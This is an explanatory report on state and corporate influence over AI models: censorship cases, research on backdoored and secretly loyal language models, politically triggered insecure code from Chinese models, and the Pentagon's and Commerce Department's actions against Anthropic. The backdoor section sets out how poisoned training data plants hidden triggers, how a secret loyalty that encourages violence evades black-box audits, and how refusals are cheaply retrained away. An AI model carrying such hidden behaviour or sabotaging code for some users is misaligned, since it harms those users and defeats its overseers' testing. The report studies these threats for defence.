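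American officials have used legal demands as well as purchasing to put pressure on AI companies over what their models say. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on combating antisemitism. Bailey suggested such answers might break consumer-protection law. A chatbot's opinion of a president is a weak basis for a fraud case, but a company still has to pay lawyers to respond, and that expense may make it more cautious about what its chatbot says.

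### Pressure in India, Turkey and Russia

India has a well-documented case of a government complaint followed by a change. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. On 1 March the ministry advised companies to get explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indians. It withdrew that part of the advice two weeks later, after the industry objected.

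The advisory's legal force was doubtful, but Google had a large Indian business to protect and a national election was approaching. Google soon restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India, and later in other countries. It said it was being cautious with a tool that made mistakes, which was also true. The public evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some posts by xAI's Grok that had insulted President Erdoğan. The order was public and covered particular posts, so it is evidence that a state suppressed a model's output after publication, but not that xAI retrained Grok to suit Turkey.

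The evidence from Russia is thinner. In 2023 the party leader Sergei Mironov asked prosecutors to investigate an image generator made by Sber, the state-controlled bank, complaining that it drew Ukrainian flags when asked to illustrate a slogan claiming the Donbas for Russia. A politician's request is much weaker evidence than an official order. Ball and Hackemann list Russia with Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran as countries where observers have reported state intervention in models or attempts to build ones that suit the government. None of these cases is publicly documented in as much detail as China's, where the rules, test targets and regulator's reports are available.

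### Doesn't every developer impose values?

Every developer decides what its model will refuse, which sources it learns from and which questions it treats as settled. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues compared models' assessments of political figures and found that they differed by region, largely along language lines. They point out that a developer's location affects its data, languages and moderation rules together, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. People in other countries may see bias in an American model that Americans consider neutral.

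Private owners can also interfere with a model's answers as heavily as any official. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly promised to fix Grok's answers that he disagreed with, and Ball and Hackemann report that the chatbot's tone soon changed. After one update added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler. Ball and Hackemann class this as misuse, alongside state censorship, because a few powerful people were serving their own interests at the expense of users who had no say. That seems right, and a customer who worries only about governments will overlook this kind of misuse.

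State control over what models say differs from a company's own choices mainly in being harder to escape. Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can use Claude, and Anthropic can't make xAI adopt its views. China's rules bind every chatbot that the Chinese public can lawfully use, and a company that ignores them can lose its market. The government also uses these rules to protect itself from criticism, which gives it a reason to suppress accurate answers. Legal force is not a problem in itself if people can contest the law. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, but Germans can criticise that law, campaign to repeal it and challenge a conviction in court.

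Customers outside China can choose another model, so Chinese content rules restrict them much less than they restrict people in China. But these customers can avoid a slanted answer only if they notice it. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong stands nearby. A holiday-rental firm whose guests used DeepSeek would soon hear from them about a refusal like this, but would be much less likely to hear about a helpful answer that left something out.

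## Could a model hide behaviour that serves a state?

Researchers have built many models with backdoors, and ordinary tests often miss the hidden behaviour. No public case shows that a government has planted a backdoor in a released model. The closest evidence comes from tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain customers, but these results also have innocent explanations.

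### Four problems that look alike

Critics of Chinese models sometimes use "backdoor" for anything a model does that might suit Beijing. The word should cover much less.

| Problem | What the user gets | Who intended it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open censorship | A refusal or an official line on a political subject | The developer, often to satisfy a content rule | Written rules, and refusals that anyone can reproduce |
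| Accidental bias | Worse work for some people or places | Nobody | A consistent difference over many trials |
| Ordinary security flaw | Code that an attacker can break into | Nobody | A code review or a test attack |
| Deliberate backdoor | Normal work until a trigger appears, then something harmful | Whoever planted it | The trigger, plus proof that someone put it there |

Suppose the Spanish holiday-rental firm has a Chinese model write its booking website, and the site lets any guest read other guests' medical letters. This is most likely an ordinary flaw, because every model writes insecure code some of the time. If the model writes insecure code more often for Spanish firms than for Chinese ones, it has a bias, which its developer may not know about. It has a backdoor only if somebody trained it to do this. The faulty line of code could be identical in all three cases, so examining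 the website won't show which one it is.

### How a model learns a hidden condition

A model can learn to behave normally except when it meets a certain cue, or trigger, if some training examples pair the cue with a different behaviour and many others show normal behaviour without it. The trigger might be a phrase, a date, a subject or a description of the user. An employee of the developer or a contractor that supplies training data could add such examples. An outsider could publish poisoned text online, written to plant the behaviour, and wait for developers to collect it.

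Testers see only how a model responds to the inputs they try. If the trigger for hidden behaviour is a six-word phrase drawn from a list of just 1,000 words, there are a billion billion possibilities. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that models with hidden triggers can appear well behaved throughout a normal evaluation.

A backdoor can work even on a computer with no connection to the developer, as long as the trigger reaches the model. For example, a guest could type the trigger into a message to a rental firm that uses the model. The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that only summarises messages could write a false summary, while an agent with access to the firm's mailbox could forward the firm's emails to a stranger.

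### What the experiments show

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early experiment in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training a model against misbehaviour that the researchers had provoked sometimes taught it to hide the behaviour better.

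Later work by Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. An outsider could easily put that many pages online. But the trigger in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and today's leading models are much larger than those in the study.

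Lamerton and Roger tried to plant a hidden behaviour closer to what a state might want. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to secretly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. They behaved like normal assistants with everyone else.

The hidden loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the trigger condition, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. Training the models to do this took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to answer a fixed phrase with praise for the politician every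 time. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how much material a subtle loyalty requires.

The researchers then audited the models as an outside customer might, by sending prompts and reading the answers. They used five methods, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of a confession for it to complete, and tried each method 30 times on each model. They found nothing when they assumed the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or knew what triggered it but not whom it favoured. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts.

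Auditors who know what to look for can also wrongly flag a model that has no hidden loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor both the politician and the condition, the smallest Qwen model gave apparently loyal answers in 70 per cent of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect model with a clean one and try other politicians' names too.

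Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, but a single correct warning could be enough to start an investigation. However, a more skilful attacker might write poisoned examples that look harmless, and companies that release open-weight models rarely publish their training data.

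Other researchers try to detect inputs that set off a backdoor as they arrive. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared methods for doing this. Once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, every method scored above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods based on unusual patterns in the model's internal activity did less well with a complex trigger that depended on context. Such detectors could protect a customer during use, but they don't reveal the trigger in advance.

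*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the best detection rate, an average of 99.3 per cent across 40 test settings, which covered four models and two kinds of attack. The best existing method that the researchers adapted for comparison reached 54.8 per cent. Their technique works on a less common kind of model, which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from beginning to end. The technique also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless inputs. At that rate, a service with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, would get about 4,000 false alarms.

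Once they had identified the trigger, the researchers retrained the models and cut the attack's success rate from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. So a planted behaviour can survive general safety training and still be largely removed by retraining aimed at its trigger. Finding the trigger is the hard part. *BackFlush* (2026) points out that some existing defences only work if the harmful output is known beforehand, and others involve searching an impractically large number of possible triggers. A customer who downloads a model and suspects a foreign government of tampering with it would normally know neither the output nor the trigger.

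### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published the test most often cited as evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. They gave it 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of who or what the code was for, such as a bank or an industrial control system based in Tibet. They tried 121 descriptions and sent each prompt five times, which made 30,250 requests. Another AI model judged the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of the 85 answers that a person also checked.

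R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without a description of the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is closer to 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

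R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but it then replied that it couldn't help. No filter was running, so this open censorship must come from the weights. It differs from the insecure code because a customer who gets a refusal knows to use another model.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this affected its programming. Researchers have seen a similar effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in others. If this explanation is right, Chinese content rules could have made the code worse without anyone intending it.

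Chance may account for some of the effect. Among 121 descriptions, a few are likely to stand out by luck, and CrowdStrike's article gives an exact rate for only one of the political ones. Still, a critic of Chinese censorship would have guessed Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong beforehand, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. CrowdStrike also published rates for two Western models, but only for prompts that didn't describe the customer. Without the Western models' rates for Tibet, it is hard to say how much of the problem is specific to DeepSeek.

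### Attempts to repeat the finding

Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of CrowdStrike's test, but the consultancy Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, ran a similar one on newer models in May 2026. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) mainly compared code written for a US federal agency with code written for an unnamed customer. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent when the customer was the agency. The score rose by 20 per cent or less for DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, and did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the test, wrote code for the agency that was 18 per cent less vulnerable.

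These results support CrowdStrike's point that a few words about the customer can change the quality of a model's code. Kimi didn't work against Americans, so the results don't support the claim that all Chinese models do. Claude's code also changed with the customer, for the better, so such a change isn't in itself a sign of sabotage. The models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. It reported that no model had inserted a backdoor and that it had no proof of intentional flaws. It still recommended banning Chinese models from US government work. Booz Allen sells AI testing to the kind of customer that would have to enforce the ban.

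Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, published a more revealing experiment in October 2026. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reported that Qwen3-Coder was 19 per cent more likely to produce a hackable application for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. The rates were 70 and 59 per cent, according to 三村 (2026) in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, so most of the applications were insecure for either customer. Asking for secure code did not remove the American contractor's disadvantage.

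Hirundo then retrained the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. Luria presents this as proof that the problem is in the weights. It also fits CrowdStrike's innocent explanation, because bad code that disappears with the political training was probably a side effect of it. Removing that training could also remove a separately planted backdoor, but this is less likely. Hirundo benefits from the result because it publishes the corrected model. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

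### What the House committees concluded

In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their evidence includes independent research on insecure code and politically sensitive prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That research supports the finding, but the committees don't claim that anyone planned the differences.

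The point about ordinary evaluations holds even if there are no backdoors. Booz Allen observes that most companies try each prompt only once before they approve a model. A single trial can't show that a model writes faulty code 27 per cent of the time for one customer and 19 per cent for another. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Such a programme could run the thousands of trials needed to detect a difference like this.

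Nobody has publicly identified a trigger in a released model and shown evidence that a government had it put there, though the committees may know of cases that they describe only in the report's classified annex. The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the detection methods work poorly when the trigger is unknown.

### Hidden loyalties in American models

An American model could also have hidden behaviour, and most of the experiments described here would apply equally to it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in April 2025 that the people in charge of an AI company or a government might secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves. Leaders who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. That check would weaken if AI systems did much of their work and secretly served one person. Systems that help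 train their successors could pass the loyalty on.

This argument is about future systems with far more responsibility than today's. A plot would also have to go unnoticed by the many engineers who train and test a leading model, any of whom might expose it. But a few people with access to the final stages of training might be able to carry it out, and Lamerton and Roger show that outsiders could find the hidden behaviour hard to detect. Their loyal models were small and failed to act about 30 per cent of the time, so the experiment makes the danger more plausible but does not show that anyone could do this reliably in a leading commercial model.

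In one documented case, an insider altered an American model in a powerful person's favour by changing its instructions, not its weights. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. Users found the instruction because they could get Grok to reveal it, but they could not have read the same preference in its weights.

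The US government has also hidden weaknesses in commercial products. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. The scheme lasted for decades, and many customers never suspected it. This history gives a foreign ministry a fair reason to be wary of American AI, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done anything similar.

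Booz Allen's good result for Claude doesn't settle this concern, because an American backdoor would be least likely to harm a US federal agency. A fairer comparison with the tests on Qwen would check whether Claude writes worse code for a Chinese ministry than for a US agency.

### What open weights change

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. They can record the open-weight model's internal activity as it answers. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which fairly simple measurements of this kind detected the backdoors from the 2024 experiment. In another study they cite, researchers used such methods to recover a model's hidden objective, but asking the model about it never worked. A foreign researcher can try these techniques on Qwen but not on Claude or GPT, unless the developer grants special access.

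A downloaded copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so test results remain valid for that copy. The provider of a hosted model can replace it overnight, or in principle give one customer a different version.

Outsiders can also retrain open weights cheaply. The House report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, estimates that $4,400 was enough to retrain Zhipu's newest model to refuse between 3 and 6 per cent of the requests that its safeguards should block, down from about 95 per cent. People who remove refusals can check their work by asking the same questions again, but that check doesn't work for an unknown backdoor, because the model behaves normally both before and after the retraining.

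Access to a model's weights doesn't reveal why it behaves as it does. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a prompt mentions Uyghurs and makes the resulting code worse. The pattern would look the same whether an intelligence officer had ordered it, an engineer had produced it by accident while preparing for a content inspection, or the model had picked it up from the web. To find out which, the researcher would need the training data, the company's internal messages or the testimony of someone who worked on the model.

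## Can a government punish an AI company's terms or cut off its users?

The US government did both to Anthropic, an American company, in 2026. In March the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. That order lasted 18 days. The supply-chain designation was still in force in late November under one of the two laws the Defense Department had used.

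### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the terms for these agencies became looser than those for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these two limits were in place, after vetting the company for 18 months.

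In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

The department objected mainly to a supplier making this decision. American law already limits what the armed forces may do, and the department thought a software company should not add its own limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The department also had a practical worry, because commanders need to know beforehand whether a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December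 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what the country needs for its defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use while the second assumes the country needs it. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, refused on 26 February.

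The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this ban on contractors.

### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two procurement laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

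| | Section 3252 (enacted 2011) | Section 4713 (enacted 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use |
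| What an exclusion covers | National-security systems | Information technology more widely, including contractors' use of it |
| Result in court | Struck down in California, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws also require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The second law burdens contractors more. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that companies with the relevant contract clause must check whether they use a designated supplier's products in their work for the department. They have three business days to report any use they find and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it. The government conceded that, under the first law, a contractor could still use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national-security system.

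Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". American officials usually make such claims about Chinese suppliers. But evidence that the government did not rebut showed that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a later version.

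### Why one court struck the label down

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government in August.

Lin held that the 2011 law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Openly refusing a contract term is not covert. Anthropic's two limits were also only contractual promises, which it had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic, which it blamed partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

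The department's conduct supports Lin's doubts about its motives. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. In April the company briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A government that really expected sabotage would be very unlikely to negotiate a new contract with the company or use its model, although agencies can disagree, and Michael may have thought that a signed contract would remove the danger.

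### Why the other court upheld it

The second designation stayed in force throughout because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. In September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk.

The majority took its definitions from ordinary usage, in which to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. On those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

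Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The department could keep an old copy that Anthropic can't change, but that copy would soon be outdated. A buyer that wants current models therefore depends on what the supplier decides when it trains the next one. Airbnb likewise controls its copies of Qwen but has no say in what Alibaba puts into the next version.

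The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The other disputed event was a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation, and said this made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The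 D.C. Circuit thought the episode had still left the department reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The judges disagreed about the government's motive. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Lin found that it had retaliated against the company for its speech.

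Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversion carried out by deception, because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that opposes the ruling, quotes Henderson's warning that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions". Any company that replaced Anthropic would know that it must accept the secretary's terms or face the same label.

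The majority has a fair argument from the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary". Its worry about new versions is also plausible, since a buyer's tests can miss hidden behaviour. But every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and shapes each new version. If that is enough to meet the definition, OpenAI and Google meet it too, and the secretary can choose which developer to punish. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures might have limited this power, but the majority let the department make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

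In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

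### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company said the letter required it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

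The letter made no exception for people from allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this kind of restriction could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

The department partly eased the order on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

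### Is using a model an export?

The government has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, thinks the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, and finds that theory at least plausible. These rules control technology as well as physical goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's home country. So a company may need an export licence before an engineer from India can open a controlled file in San Francisco.

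New export rules normally take time to write and publish. To act faster, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once and applies only to companies that receive a letter. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

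A great deal depends on what exactly the department counted as the export.

| What the rules might control | Who would lose access | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach the weights | Well, because the weights are themselves technology |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who can get such answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
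| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Poorly, because using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export |

When a customer in Madrid sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent to Spain. A rule about weights would therefore not affect that customer. The House of Representatives evidently thought existing export controls did not cover this kind of use, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology.

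The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that if Anthropic's filters can't stop dangerous answers from reaching foreigners, only cutting off all foreigners can. The legality of the order therefore depends partly on how well the filters worked.

Such an order is also harder for a company to fight in court than a procurement decision. The 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies and which Anthropic used against the Pentagon in California. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but its users would have had to wait while the case proceeded.

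### The argument over the facts

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5, or a way past its safeguards. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the government used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

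Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws. The company added that the government had known about these flaws before the model's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

The dispute is hard to settle without the test results. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, blocking one company's models did little to keep the information from foreign hackers. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Both facts make it easier to suspect that the government was acting on a grudge. But Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success and no obvious reason to exaggerate, so if it was the source, the warning deserves some weight. The end of the ban doesn't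 settle the dispute either, because Anthropic may have improved its safeguards or the government may have decided that it had overreacted.

An export control is also an odd remedy for a model that could help criminals break into computers. As written, the letter would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from other users and had to cut off everyone.

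### Government access before release

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to test powerful models early. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with the developer's trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that public release usually comes after the trusted partners get access, so ordinary customers could wait longer than 30 days. The government uses a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to be included.

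The executive order states that it creates no compulsory licensing or approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a requirement exists in practice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said publicly that the government had requested the limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

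This is well-documented evidence of informal influence, because OpenAI described the request and said that it had complied. The evidence doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, and it would have been reckless to ignore that. The think tank, which strongly opposes the administration, fears that officials could use the same influence to demand changes to what a model says or to favour companies with political connections, but it gives no example of either.

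The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that the public still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

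The question about other governments matters because some of them also test American models. The British government's AI Security Institute has examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a powerful model to evaluate it. If the American framework forbids early sharing, British testers will have to wait until the model is public. If it also restricts access after release, a developer could face conflicting demands from the American government and the Commission.

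If a model is good at finding software flaws, American agencies could also use the 30 days of early access to repair their own systems or to look for ways into other people's. Nothing published shows that they have done the latter. A foreign government has the same reason to worry about it that American officials have to worry about China's rule, which requires companies to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days.

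The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary arrangement with American developers can't do much about a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### What a customer abroad stands to lose

If the Spanish holiday-rental firm had built its guest service on Fable 5, the service would have stopped working on the night of 12 June, and nobody in Spain could have appealed. The firm might have switched to another supplier or to an older Claude model, since the order named only two models. Switching would have been easy for a program that summarises refund requests, but much harder for a company with a model built deep into a larger system. DoorDash, for example, estimated that it would need six months to replace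 one of its Chinese models.

Customers had already lost access to American software because of government sanctions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services.

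While these cut-offs affected one official and one company, the June order affected all of Anthropic's customers outside the United States, regardless of their conduct or how friendly their government was. It was still in force on 17 June, when G7 leaders met Trump and the heads of American AI companies in Evian, France. America's allies had already begun to prepare for this kind of risk. The International Criminal Court, whose members include most of those allies, decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product, and several European governments want AI services under their own control.

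The Pentagon case could discourage AI companies from asking for limits that protect foreigners, and customers abroad may never find out. US surveillance law gives people abroad little protection, so a supplier's own terms may be the main limit on what an American agency does with its model. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covers only Americans, so it would not have helped a user in Madrid. A company that wanted to protect foreigners as well would now know how much revenue a refusal can cost. Anthropic told the California court that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the measures against it took effect.

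No comparable public dispute has occurred in China. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use "in any way", but there is no public sign that DeepSeek tried to enforce the ban or that officials objected to it. The company dropped the ban when it moved to a standard open-source licence in 2025. A Chinese founder thinking of refusing the armed forces would have to consider what happened to Jack Ma, and would be unlikely to get a hearing like Anthropic's.

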